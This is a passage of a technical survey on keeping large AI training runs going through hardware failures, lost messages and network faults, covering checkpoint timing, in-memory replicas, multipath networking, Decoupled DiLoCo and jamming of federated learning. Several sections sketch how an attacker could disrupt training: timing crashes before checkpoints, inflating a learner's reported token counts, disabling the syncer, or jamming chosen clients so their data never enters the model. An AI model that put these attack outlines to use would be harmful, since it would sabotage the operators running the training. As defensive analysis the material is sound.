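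When a training job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the programs on all the machines are doing, looks for the outliers, and removes the whole pipeline group that contains them, rather than first finding the exact machine. A group may have eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because idling thousands of GPUs wastes more computing capacity than losing a few good machines. However, an attacker who could hang one machine might get seven healthy ones removed as well.

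Meta's tool traces which GPUs are waiting for which others to find the server that is holding up the job. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

### How often to save a checkpoint

The usual way to recover is to replace the broken machine and restart the whole job from its last checkpoint. The job then repeats the work it did after that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save can delay training.

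Suppose that training pauses for a time *w* at each save, that failures come every *T* on average, and that the job saves at intervals of *Δ*. Saving then takes up about *w*/*Δ* of the time. A failure lands on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up about *Δ*/(2*T*). The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives:

*Δ* = √(2*wT*)

Young's formula estimates the best interval between saves as the square root of twice the save time multiplied by the average time between failures. For a 60-second save and three hours between failures, that is √(2 × 60 × 10,800), or 1,138 seconds, which is about 19 minutes. Faster saves matter a great deal on large clusters because failures are more frequent there.

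| Pause for each save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost to saves and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3 hours | 19 minutes | 10.5% |
| 60 seconds | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 1 second | 3 hours | 2.5 minutes | 1.4% |
| 1 second | 18 minutes | 46 seconds | 4.3% |

The formula is an approximation that works best when the interval between saves is much shorter than the time between failures. It also leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on how often the job saves. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes on roughly 100,000 GPUs. Finding a replacement machine could take five minutes unless one was already on standby. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 but about 200 seconds for 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with the normal 20 seconds.

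They conclude that ordinary synchronous training would be productive only 44% of the time at this scale, since a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart leave just eight minutes for training. That figure may be too low. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the failure rate of their own 32,000-GPU job would imply a gap of about 50 minutes, which would raise productive time to 80%. But both percentages leave out work repeated after a failure, and a new cluster may well fail more often than a mature one. In their test on 98,000 GPUs, letting the surviving replicas continue instead of restarting everything cut the stall to three minutes.

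Young's formula also assumes that failures happen at random times. An attacker who knew the schedule could cause a failure just before each save and destroy a full interval of work, instead of the half interval that a random failure destroys on average. If a job took ten minutes to restart, an attacker who crashed a machine every ten minutes could stop it from making any progress.

### Copies in memory and spare machines

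Saving checkpoints to the memory of other machines is much faster than saving them to a remote storage system. ByteRobust does this after every training step, copying the data mostly when the network would otherwise be idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 1%. Each machine keeps its backup outside its own pipeline group, so removing the whole group after a hang doesn't destroy both copies.

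ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready, with the software already installed and tested. It keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. The spares, together with the rest of the restart design, made restarts up to about 11 times faster than resubmitting the whole job. Wan and colleagues also consider a failed network switch, which would take out 32 machines at once, but they give this a probability of 1%, so it hardly affects their average. An attacker who disabled the switch would take out far more machines than four spares could replace.

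PHOENIX combines spare nodes with in-memory copies of training state. Training must store the weights and also a set of running averages for each weight, known as the optimizer state. The replicas already hold the same weights, but the optimizer state is divided among them, so each node sends its share to a neighbour after every step. When a node fails, a spare gets the weights from a healthy replica and the optimizer state from the neighbour. The other nodes pause while this happens, and the job loses at most one step of work.

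Xie and colleagues tested the PHOENIX recovery system by causing failures in live training jobs. Recovery took 17.1 seconds on 32 GPUs and 29.8 seconds on 512, compared with about 150 seconds for an ordinary restart. Model size made little difference. Most of the recovery time went into rebuilding the connections between GPUs. This step took longer on larger clusters, so recovery on 100,000 GPUs could take much longer. PHOENIX doesn't handle software bugs or silent data corruption.

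In a longer comparison, one failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint. An ordinary restart would have repeated about 82 minutes of work, while PHOENIX was running again in half a minute. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ordinary method saved a checkpoint only every 2.9 hours. For that job's save time and two failures in 2.4 days, Young's formula gives an interval of about 23 minutes between checkpoints.

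The risk of losing optimizer state depends heavily on where its copies are stored. Xie and colleagues consider a high failure rate of one in 10,000 per switch per training step. If each piece of optimizer state and its only copy are under different switches, the chance of losing both over 100,000 steps is at most about 13%. A second copy under a third switch reduces this to about one in 78,000. If the original and its copy share a switch, every failure of that switch destroys both, which would happen about ten times over the run. The first two estimates assume that the switches fail independently.

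### Recovery on the same hardware

Many failures leave the hardware usable. In ByteDance's 19 large jobs, 22.7% of failures went away when the job restarted on the same machines. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system for these cases. Normally, a training program that crashes loses everything it had in GPU memory. In Leto, a separate program on the same server holds the weights and optimizer state, so they survive the crash. A standby copy of the training program has already set up its connections and can take over.

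A memory fault may damage part of the stored model, so Leto keeps extra data in the server's ordinary memory that it can use to rebuild the missing pieces. A crash may also interrupt a weight update. Leto therefore updates the weights in small chunks and tracks which are complete, so it can finish the update instead of going back to an old checkpoint.

On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, with a failure every ten minutes, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems in the comparison. One system that already used copies in memory and prepared spares took 88 seconds to recover a model on 64 GPUs, with 35 seconds for loading and setup and 53 seconds for repeating lost work. Kim and colleagues also report more than 95% productive time in a simulation of 131,072 GPUs.

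This approach could help against an attack that crashes programs or briefly interrupts a link. It doesn't help if the attack destroys the machine, in which case Leto goes back to ordinary checkpoints.

### Multipath Reliable Connection

According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a single network failure used to crash many training jobs or stall them for many seconds while the switches computed new routes. In May 2026 OpenAI published Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a network protocol it developed with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Intel. OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest supercomputers with Nvidia GB200 chips, including those in Microsoft's Fairwater data centres.

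The design starts with parallel networks called planes. Engineers can split an 800-gigabit network card's single fast connection into eight slower ones, each leading to a switch in a different plane. A card that loses one connection still has seven-eighths of its capacity. Each switch can also serve more connections when they are slower, so two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs, where a conventional network would need three or four layers. Araujo, Chow and colleagues, in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, calculate that losing a link between the layers reduces a node's capacity by 0.4% with eight planes, compared with 3% with a single plane.

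The older protocol, RoCE, normally sends each transfer along one path, while MRC spreads the packets of a transfer over a hundred or more paths across all the planes. Every packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so packets can arrive in any order. If a packet goes missing, the sender stops using that path, resends the packet along another and tests the old path in the background until it works again. This response takes a few tens of microseconds, while conventional networks can need seconds or even tens of seconds to stabilize. A lost packet could also mean that a switch was overloaded. To distinguish overload from a failed path, MRC lets an overloaded switch cut off the packet's contents and forward only the header, which prompts the receiver to request the data again.

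MRC also uses fixed routes. The sender writes the list of switches into each packet's address, and the switches follow it. In most networks, switches constantly exchange information and work out new routes when something breaks. The MRC team turned this off because the sender had usually avoided the fault already, and a second correction from the switches only unbalanced the traffic. Fixed routes also get around a bug in which a switch appears to be working but has stopped forwarding packets, because the sender detects the missing packets and uses another route.

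In production, OpenAI saw several links between the two layers of switches drop out and come back every minute, with no measurable effect on training. During a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical transceiver, the part that converts between electrical signals and light, repeatedly cut four connections to network cards. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, and the job didn't crash. In a job on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four upper-layer switches. In the one case that Araujo and colleagues show in detail, about a quarter of the connections lost packets when the switch stopped forwarding. Throughput dipped briefly, but the reboot itself didn't affect it.

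The direct comparison of MRC with RoCE used small test networks because no large cluster was available. In one with 16 servers, seven senders overloaded a single receiver while an unrelated transfer went to another machine in the same rack. The unrelated transfer lost about 25% of its speed under RoCE, with its usual congestion control and one connection per transfer, but was unaffected under MRC. This is encouraging for tenants worried about their neighbours' traffic, although the senders weren't trying to get around the protocol.

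The network cards on OpenAI's four-plane cluster send all four connections through one transceiver, so if the transceiver drops out, the card loses every plane and the job fails. Araujo and colleagues say this happens, but rarely. One of a card's connections can also lose many packets without failing completely. MRC can't reliably identify which end is at fault, so a separate monitoring program has to find the bad connection.

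MRC works best when a healthy path is still available. In a test with 64 GPUs, Araujo and colleagues made every network card drop packets at random, which affected all the planes at once. A loss rate of 0.1% had little effect on large transfers in an all-reduce. At 1%, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC reached only about a third of the intended throughput. The researchers consider that enough to get through a short burst of loss but not to continue training.

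## Experiments that inject node failures and lost messages into training

A failure log covers only the failures that occurred on the system the operator was running, so researchers who want to compare two designs under the same conditions have to cause the failures themselves. They kill nodes, drop messages or switch off network cards, on real hardware or in a simulator, and then measure how much training slows and whether the finished model is worse.

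### From DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo grew out of two earlier designs. In the first, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, had several groups of chips train separate copies of a model, each on its own share of the text, and merged the copies only once every 500 steps. Between merges, each group trains in the ordinary way. At a merge, the software measures how far each group's weights have moved, averages these movements and treats the average as if it were a gradient. A second training rule, the outer optimizer, then applies it to the shared weights:

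*Δ* = (1/*M*) × Σ [*θ*(*t* − *H*) − *θₘ*(*t*)]

*θ*(*t*) = OuterOpt(*θ*(*t* − *H*), *Δ*)

Here *M* is the number of groups, *H* is the number of steps between merges, *θ*(*t* − *H*) is the shared weights after the last merge, and *θₘ*(*t*) is group *m*'s current weights. If a shared weight was 1.00 and two groups have moved it to 0.90 and 0.94, *Δ* is 0.08. Simple averaging would subtract *Δ* and give 0.92. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier merges, because this gave better models.

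With eight groups, a model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Ordinary data parallelism used the same time and computing power and communicated 500 times as often, but reached 15.30. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The second design, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), divides the weights into fragments and merges them one at a time, so the network carries small, frequent transfers instead of occasional large ones. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit. Using fragments also seems to make training more stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a version that kept the model whole and continued training for five steps during each exchange. Training diverged after about 900 steps with that paper's own settings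 and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

Both designs still made every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes that requirement. Each group of chips becomes an independent learner, and the central program, the syncer, handles the merging. One fragment goes through these steps:

1. Every learner keeps training on its own data. After each step, it tells the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
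2. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits until a quorum of learners has reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits slightly longer so that more learners can report. This extra wait is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported and leaves out the rest.
5. It merges their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and applies the outer optimizer.
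6. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own copies and carry on.

One of the 24 fragments is due at every step. An exchange may take as long as two training steps, which determines how much time the syncer can spare:

*spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to synchronise)*

If a step takes one second, the quorum arrives after 0.3 seconds, and synchronising takes 0.5 seconds, then the spare time is 1.2 seconds. The grace window uses only part of this, at most one step. A slow learner can therefore miss a merge, but it can't delay one for long once there is a quorum.

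Each learner's weight is its token count multiplied by its tokens per step. For example, a learner that has lost a fifth of its chips may take as many steps as the others but process 20% fewer tokens in each. Its weight is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times that of a learner with all its chips.

Merging also has to work for any number of learners. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so averaging partly cancels them out. If each change has size *R*, the average of *M* changes has size about *R*/√*M*, so eight learners would move the shared weights only about a third as far as one. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the sizes and directions separately, which keeps the merged change at about *R* however many learners contribute. With 16 learners, using this method for everything except the embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers) raised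 a small model's average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6.

### The cost of a small quorum

Vision scores dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 under a quorum of one in a test on mixed hardware. Four learners ran on one type of Google TPU chip and four on another, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest. The team added a further 10% variation in speed.

When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips were busy only 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised goodput to 100%, but the vision score fell and the average text score dropped from 54.4 to 51.4. The learners were out of step, so usually only one was ready at a time and the syncer merged its weights alone. The grace window let the syncer collect several learners' weights at once, which almost restored the vision score and raised the text score to 55.3.

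A quorum of one is safe for the model only if most merges include more than one learner. The grace window achieves this when learners differ slightly in speed, but not when most of them are down or unreachable.

### Failures on a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips

The largest test combined a simulator with real training. The simulator scheduled random failures, again assuming one per chip per year, and brought each lost block of chips back after a random delay. The team then followed this schedule while training a model of five billion weights on a trillion tokens with roughly a thousand real chips, skipping the same merges and reducing batches in proportion to the missing chips. The goodput figures therefore come from the simulator, while the benchmark scores come from the trained models.

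They compared eight decoupled learners with elastic data parallelism, which pauses the whole cluster after each failure and restarts on the surviving chips.

| Simulated chips | Method | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | Elastic | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| No failures | Decoupled | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| 150,000 | Elastic | 88% | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| 150,000 | Decoupled | 98% | 70.1 | 59.4 |
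| 1.2 million | Elastic | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 1.2 million | Decoupled | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

At 1.2 million chips, the decoupled run would finish the same amount of training in about a third less time. The scores differ by less than a point, in no consistent direction, so there is little sign that the failures harmed the model. A mixture-of-experts model gave similar results. Results were more mixed after the team trained the five-billion-weight models further to make them more useful. The one that had trained through failures scored higher than the failure-free data-parallel model on a maths test (28.7 to 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.3 to 21.4).

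Dividing the cluster more finely is useful only up to a point. In tests on a two-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 16 learners raised goodput from 88% to 93% but lowered the average text score from 55.4 to 53.9. The team expects that larger models and longer training would reduce this drop in score.

The choice of comparison probably overstates the advantage of Decoupled DiLoCo. A comparison with the method of Salpekar and colleagues, which lets the surviving replicas continue, would be more informative. Simulated uptime at 2.4 million chips was also only 99%, even with 16 learners, although the abstract claims "strictly zero global downtime" with millions of simulated chips.

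In a separate test on a real long-distance network, the team trained a model of 12 billion weights using eight learners spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all the learners in one data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived because they had not reserved extra bandwidth, which a company planning such a run would normally do. But the test shows that the design can cope with slow links, mainly because it needs around a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

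### Updates that arrive late

Late messages can do more damage than missing ones, because an old update may push the weights in a direction that no longer helps. The outer optimizer in DiLoCo applies every update at full strength, however old it is. Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, tested this by delaying updates while training a model with one billion weights. With a delay of 8 merges the loss reached 241, and with 16 it reached 319. Random guessing would give a loss of about 10.8, so training had failed completely.

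Their alternative gives older updates less weight and discards them after 32 merges. An update that is 16 merges late gets about 2% of the weight of a fresh one. The loss was 9.94 with a delay of 8 merges and 7.44 with a delay of 16.

This is weak evidence for the new method. The runs lasted only 150 merges, so the model was still very poor even with no delay, with a loss of 7.48. The longer delay also gave a better result than the shorter one, which suggests a lot of noise. The standard optimizer's failure is much clearer, but Shah and Sun note that delays in Decoupled DiLoCo are normally far shorter. Its syncer also leaves out learners that haven't reported, so it has less need to apply their old changes later.

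Under the standard optimizer, an attacker who could cause long message delays could wreck the model. Shah and Sun acknowledge that under the alternative, an attacker could slow training by making most updates so late that they hardly count.

### Training with lost messages

Most training networks resend lost data until it arrives. This protects the calculation but can make it very slow. In tests by Araujo and colleagues, the older RoCE protocol became almost unusable when 1% of packets were lost. In *Distributed Training under Packet Loss*, Weintraub, Banner and Orda (2025) tried continuing without the missing data.

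In this design, each worker is responsible for one part of the weights, called a shard. Every worker computes gradients for the whole model and sends the gradients for each shard to the worker responsible for it. That worker averages the gradients that arrive, dividing by the number received rather than the number expected. It then updates its shard and sends the new weights to the other workers. A worker that misses this message keeps its old copy of the shard until a later update arrives.

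If losses are random, the average of the surviving gradients is correct in expectation, though noisier than usual. The copies of the weights also can't drift apart indefinitely, because any two workers that both receive the latest message have identical copies again. Weintraub and colleagues calculate that the expected squared difference between two copies of a weight settles at:

2*p*/(1 + *p*) × *σ*²

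where *p* is the chance of losing a message and *σ*² is the average squared size of one update. This is slightly too optimistic. The proof assumes that a worker that misses one message has received the one before, but a worker can miss several in a row. Allowing for this gives 2*p*/(1 − *p*²) × *σ*² if successive updates are unrelated, which is two-thirds higher at a loss rate of 40%. The main conclusion survives, since the difference still doesn't grow as training continues.

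They tested the method by training the seven-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model for 5,000 steps on 64 accelerators, randomly discarding shards of gradients and weights.

| Messages lost | Perplexity on new text | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.653 | – |
| 10% | 10.778 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 10.934 | 2.6% |
| 30% | 11.055 | 3.8% |
| 40% | 11.362 | 6.7% |

Weintraub and colleagues report that 10% packet loss changed perplexity by at most 0.8%, but that figure matches the result on the training text. On new text, the change was 1.2%. Both figures show the model getting only slightly worse at a loss rate that would cripple a system that needs every packet to arrive.

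However, the experiment measured only the quality of the model. It simulated message losses in software, so it did not measure how fast training would run on a network that really lost messages. The simulated losses also affected only the exchange of gradients and updated weights, not the activations that pass between pipeline stages or the partial results of tensor parallelism. A missing activation would leave the next stage with missing or incomplete input.

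The message losses were also independent of each other, which is unrealistic for many real faults and even more so for an attack. Suppose an attacker blocked every gradient message from 6 of 64 workers. Only about 9% of gradient messages would be lost, which is within the range the experiment covered, but the model would learn nothing from those workers' data. This might not matter if all the workers had similar text, but it would if those six held most of the text in one language. If the attacker instead blocked all the updated weights sent to one worker, that worker's copy of the model would fall further and further behind, because the limit on drift applies only if some messages eventually get through.

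### All-reduce around a damaged connection

A server often has several network cards, so it can remain reachable after losing one. Yet the standard software for all-reduce has traditionally aborted the whole job after a network error. *R2CC* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) modifies this software so the job can continue after such an error. Multipath Reliable Connection sends packets around network faults, while R2CC works one level higher and can also change how much data each server handles.

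When a connection fails, R2CC first alerts the servers at both ends over a separate network. A third server helps test which end is at fault. The two servers then agree on the last piece of data that arrived safely and resume from there over a backup connection that R2CC set up when the job began. Finally, R2CC spreads the failed network card's traffic over the remaining cards.

The damaged server still has less bandwidth than the others, and a ring all-reduce runs only as fast as its slowest server. R2CC reduces this problem by dividing the data. For example, if one of four servers has lost a quarter of its bandwidth, all four run a normal all-reduce on three-quarters of the data, while the three healthy servers combine the last quarter among themselves. The damaged server then needs only one more exchange to add its own values and get the totals. This cuts its load from 2 to 1.75 times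 the size of the data.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four real servers, each with eight H100 GPUs and eight network cards. With one card disabled, training a 2.7-billion-weight model slowed by 0.24%. A system that excluded the affected GPU instead slowed training by 3.14%. For a 13-billion-weight model that used tensor and pipeline parallelism, excluding a GPU was impossible because part of the model would be missing, but R2CC slowed training by only 0.38%. With two cards disabled on the same server, the slowdowns were 0.44% and 1.01%. In a simulation of 512 GPUs with ten failures at once, the slowdown was 4.3%.

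These numbers are small partly because all-reduce takes up only part of each training step. The all-reduce itself can slow down much more. It takes 53% longer when one of 16 servers loses half its bandwidth, according to the formula that Wang and colleagues derive for R2CC.

*Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) presents a way to avoid almost all of this delay. A damaged GPU has to send its own values and receive the totals, but the others can do the rest of the work. The method, OptCC, has four stages:

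1. The healthy GPUs add up their values among themselves.
2. They send these partial sums to the damaged GPU.
3. The damaged GPU adds its own values and sends back the totals.
4. The healthy GPUs share the totals with each other.

OptCC cuts the data into many segments, so the slow link can carry one segment while the fast links carry others. Whether the slow link still adds delay depends on how much bandwidth it has left. If each GPU has *n* values and a healthy link carries one value per unit of time, a normal ring all-reduce takes about 2*n* units. A link that is *ℓ* times slower needs at least *ℓn* units to carry the damaged GPU's share. If the link keeps at least half its speed, *ℓ* is at most 2, and the slow transfer fits within the time the healthy links need anyway. With 128 GPUs, the unavoidable delay is then less than 1%.

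In simulations with a single damaged server that kept at least half its bandwidth, OptCC came within 2–6% of the speed of an undamaged network. With two damaged servers, the gap was up to 8.5%. Under the same kind of damage, R2CC took up to 57% longer than on an undamaged network. OptCC's results have yet to be confirmed on real hardware, where delays vary more than in a deterministic simulator.

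An attacker would have to disable more than half of a server's eight cards to do much harm to an OptCC all-reduce. Disabling six would make *ℓ* equal to 4, so every all-reduce involving that server would take at least twice as long, however many healthy servers took part. Disabling all eight would leave neither method a route, and the job would have to drop the server or restart. Spare cards are therefore of limited value if they all connect to the same switch.

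### If an attacker chose the failures

None of these experiments included an adversary, so any account of an attack on Decoupled DiLoCo is an inference from its published design. The design's main strength, that losing one learner doesn't stop the others, should also hold under attack. With eight equal learners and no other failures, an attacker would have to keep more than three of them down to reduce goodput to the 58% that elastic data parallelism achieved under random failures.

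Repeatedly attacking the same learner could still do more harm than the same number of random failures. Over a long run, random failures affect all learners about equally, so each learner's share of the text loses about the same amount of training, whereas a targeted attack concentrates the loss on one share. As with lost messages, this hardly matters if the operator has shuffled the text thoroughly, but it could leave a gap in the model's knowledge if each site trains on local data.

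The attacker could also exploit recovery. A learner that has been away too long has to copy a healthy learner's weights and optimizer state, which together are about three times the size of the model. This happens in the background, so it shouldn't stop the healthy learner from training. But an attacker who disrupted the recovering learner again just as each recovery finished could keep it from contributing much, and each recovery would repeat the large transfer over the network.

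The syncer also uses what the learners report without checking it. A learner's weight in the merge depends on the square of its token count, so one that reported twice its true token count without changing its step count would get four times its proper weight. Among eight otherwise equal learners, its share of the merge would rise from 12.5% to 36%. Google had no reason to defend against this because it controlled all the learners in these experiments, but a network of volunteers would have reason to.

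The most attractive target is the syncer, which the team assumes is stable. If an attacker disabled it, measured goodput could stay close to 100% while the learners' copies of the model gradually diverged into eight different models. An outage would also stop new coordinated checkpoints, because the syncer tells learners when to save them, and would prevent failed learners from rejoining, because each needs a fragment from the syncer first.

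Splitting the syncer into eight parts may not help much. The parts combine their results with an all-reduce, which normally needs every member, so losing one part could stop all merging.

A short outage might do little damage. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, copies of a model trained separately for 1,000 steps at a time, or about 17 minutes at one second per step, with only a small loss of quality. But those models were much smaller, and the researchers had designed their method for long gaps between merges. Decoupled DiLoCo normally merges every fragment once in 24 steps, so its settings might not suit copies that have drifted for much longer.

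A backup syncer at another site is the obvious defence, and it should need few extra resources because a syncer uses far less memory and computing power than a learner. However, if a network partition separated the sites, a quorum of one would let both syncers keep merging and produce two different models. A quorum of five of the eight learners would prevent this, but training would then have no working syncer whenever fewer than five learners could reach the same one.

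## Experiments on jamming and congesting the links

The tests of Decoupled DiLoCo and of training under packet loss removed chips and messages at random. Other researchers have staged deliberate attacks on the links, using a small 5G network, a simulation of vehicles in traffic, and shared machines in data centres. Such attackers delay or block messages rather than sending false values, and they can often choose the victim or the moment.

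### How interference and excess traffic delay messages

A radio receiver can decode a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. A jammer adds noise on that frequency until the receiver makes too many errors. The receiver then discards the damaged message and the sender tries again, usually at a lower speed. Messages therefore arrive late under weak jamming and not at all under strong jamming.

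Congestion on a cabled network begins when traffic reaches a switch faster than the outgoing link can carry it. The excess waits in a queue in the switch's memory. When the memory fills up, the switch has to drop packets or signal neighbouring devices to stop sending.

Blocking every link takes a lot of power or traffic, but a synchronous system stalls when a single message is missing. Suppose accidental interference independently blocks each client's update in 5% of rounds. With *n* clients, the chance that at least one update is missing is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three clients and more than 99% for 100. An attacker can stall every round by jamming just one client each time, however many clients there are.

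An attacker can also save effort by timing the jamming. In federated learning, a device receives the current model, trains on its own data and then uploads its update. Jamming the device while it trains achieves nothing, so an attacker who can tell when the upload begins can stay silent until then. This also makes the jammer harder to find.

### Jamming one client in a 5G cell

*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) tested this kind of attack on a real 5G cell with three client devices, which trained models and exchanged them with a server. The attacker first listened to the base station's instructions, which set when each device transmits and on which frequencies. These instructions aren't encrypted, although the model updates are. From the timing and size of the scheduled transmissions, the attacker's software worked out what type of model a client was training, scoring 0.93 on a scale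 where 1 means no errors. The attacker then jammed the uploads of selected clients.

The table gives the results for synchronous training. Convolutional networks mostly process images, and recurrent networks process sequences.

| | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Average normal round | 44 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average jammed round | 243 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Increase in total training time | 152% | 157% |
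| Final accuracy without jamming | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| Final accuracy with jamming | 0.894 | 0.905 |

Rounds returned to their normal length as soon as the jamming stopped. Accuracy barely changed, because the server eventually got every update. The recurrent network's accuracy did fall by 1.3 percentage points, but Shuvo and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated the test, so this could be chance. They also don't report the jammer's power.

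Jamming made the recurrent network's rounds about 7.5 times as long and the convolutional network's about 5.5 times as long. The recurrent network's relative slowdown seems to have been larger mainly because its normal rounds were shorter. Jamming added 169 seconds to each of its rounds, compared with 199 seconds for the convolutional network.

If the other rounds took their normal time, the totals imply that the attacker jammed only about a third of the convolutional network's rounds and a quarter of the recurrent network's. Jamming every round would have made training 5.5 to 7.5 times as long. A jammer that never stopped could hold up a round indefinitely, because the server couldn't proceed without the missing update.

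Asynchronous training continued despite jamming, but stale and partial updates got into the model and its loss went up. A short burst of jamming raised the convolutional network's loss to about 4, but the loss fell back within a few updates. Continuous jamming raised the loss by 6.66 compared with an undisturbed run.

The recurrent network reacted more slowly. The jamming lasted from about update 39 to update 45, but the loss kept rising for about another 15 updates, peaked near update 60 and then declined. The final loss was only 0.16 higher than without jamming, and accuracy was almost the same (0.626 against 0.628). On average, the loss was 1.47 higher than normal during the jamming and 0.83 higher during the rest of the run. One likely reason for the delay is that clients kept training from a model that already contained stale updates.

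Decoupled DiLoCo lost little quality under random failures, perhaps because it leaves absent learners out of a merge, whereas the server in the 5G test mixed in stale contributions. Even without jamming, the asynchronous recurrent network was much less accurate than the synchronous one (0.628 against 0.918), though the two runs may have differed in length. An operator who switched to asynchronous training just to resist jamming could lose more accuracy from the switch than from jamming.

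Shuvo and colleagues argue that identifying the model lets an attacker jam selectively instead of blindly. But they didn't compare this with jamming a client at random, and synchronous training stalled with both types of model. The attacker most needs to know which devices are training at all, and the software was bad at detecting this. It wrongly accepted 89% of traffic from unfamiliar models or ordinary activity as one of its known model types, so in a busy cell the attacker might jam people who were watching videos.

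### Defences against a jammer

A deadline is the simplest defence for synchronous training. If the server in the 5G test had closed every round after 60 seconds and used whatever had arrived, jamming a third of the convolutional network's rounds would have lengthened training by about 12% instead of 152%.

Each training round that leaves out a jammed client loses that client's data, which the other clients may not have. An attacker who jammed the same hospital in every round could keep its patients' data out of the model while training appeared to run normally. The server could reduce this harm by accepting late updates at a lower weight, as Shah and Sun proposed, but they tested their method only with artificial delays, not against a jammer.

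A fallback channel would let the client send its update another way, for example over Wi-Fi or a cable. Even a slow connection would do, because an update takes about four bytes per weight, or about 4 MB for a model with a million weights. The fallback has to use frequencies that the attacker isn't jamming.

Changing frequency is a much older idea. If a device can use any of ten channels and the jammer doesn't know which one it is using, the jammer must guess or spread its power over all ten, leaving a tenth on each. But a 5G device transmits on the frequencies that the base station assigns, and the attacker in this test could read the assignments. Changing frequency would therefore work less well against this attacker, unless the network also hid its scheduling instructions.

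Shuvo and colleagues didn't test any of these three defences, but they did try to hide the victim by padding every update to a fixed size of 5 or 10 MB. Padding to 5 MB completely hid the convolutional network, but at 10 MB the attacker still recognised it 85% of the time. Neither size hid the recurrent network. Overall, the attacker was right in about 80% of cases, since padding doesn't change the rhythm of the rounds. Padding also increased traffic by 14% to 89%.

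### Vehicles that learn from their neighbours

A design without a central server removes one obvious target. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data to learn from. Each vehicle trained a small neural network to recognise when another vehicle was flooding the network with messages, then averaged its weights with those of the vehicles in radio range, so that what one vehicle learned could spread over several hops.

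Sharing raised average accuracy from 0.681 to 0.800. To simulate jamming, the researchers cut all incoming connections to chosen vehicles, starting with those that had reached the highest accuracy through sharing.

| Vehicles jammed | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.695 |
| 20 | 0.776 | 0.691 |
| 40 | 0.768 | 0.680 |
| 50 | 0.741 | 0.560 |
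| 70 | 0.719 | 0.475 |
| All | 0.681 | 0.472 |

Average accuracy fell gradually as more vehicles were jammed. With 50 jammed, the network had lost about half the benefit of sharing. The worst-off vehicle's accuracy held up until 40 were jammed, dropped sharply at 50, and was no better than guessing at 70.

A real attacker couldn't know which vehicles would perform best, but could observe which ones had the most connections. Demir and colleagues therefore also chose which vehicles to jam by three measures of connectivity: the number of connections a vehicle had, the size of the connected group around it, and the share of time it had any connection. Jamming the top 25 by any of these measures lowered average accuracy to about 0.76, slightly below the 0.769 that resulted from jamming the 30 best performers. Jamming the 70 vehicles with the most connections lowered it to 0.690, almost as low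 as with no sharing.

Demir and colleagues say that jamming the best performers is more effective than jamming vehicles at random, but they give no figures for random jamming. As a rough comparison, if jamming a vehicle removed only that vehicle's share of the benefit, jamming 25 of the 94 would give an average accuracy of 0.769. The measured 0.76 is only a little worse. For 47 vehicles, the same calculation gives 0.741, and the measured values are between 0.735 and 0.744. Choosing which vehicles to jam seems to help the attacker here, but far less than removing hubs did in the networks of Albert and colleagues.

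The simulated jammer was also unusually capable, since it blocked its victims completely and affected nothing else. Demir and colleagues suggest that directional transmissions could do this in practice. But a moving vehicle might drive out of range and catch up.

The experiments did not include a defence against jamming. In this design, a model can still reach distant vehicles through other neighbours when one vehicle is out of action, but this rerouting doesn't help a vehicle whose own receiver is jammed. That vehicle would need a fallback such as a mobile phone network, or would have to wait until it had left the jammed area.

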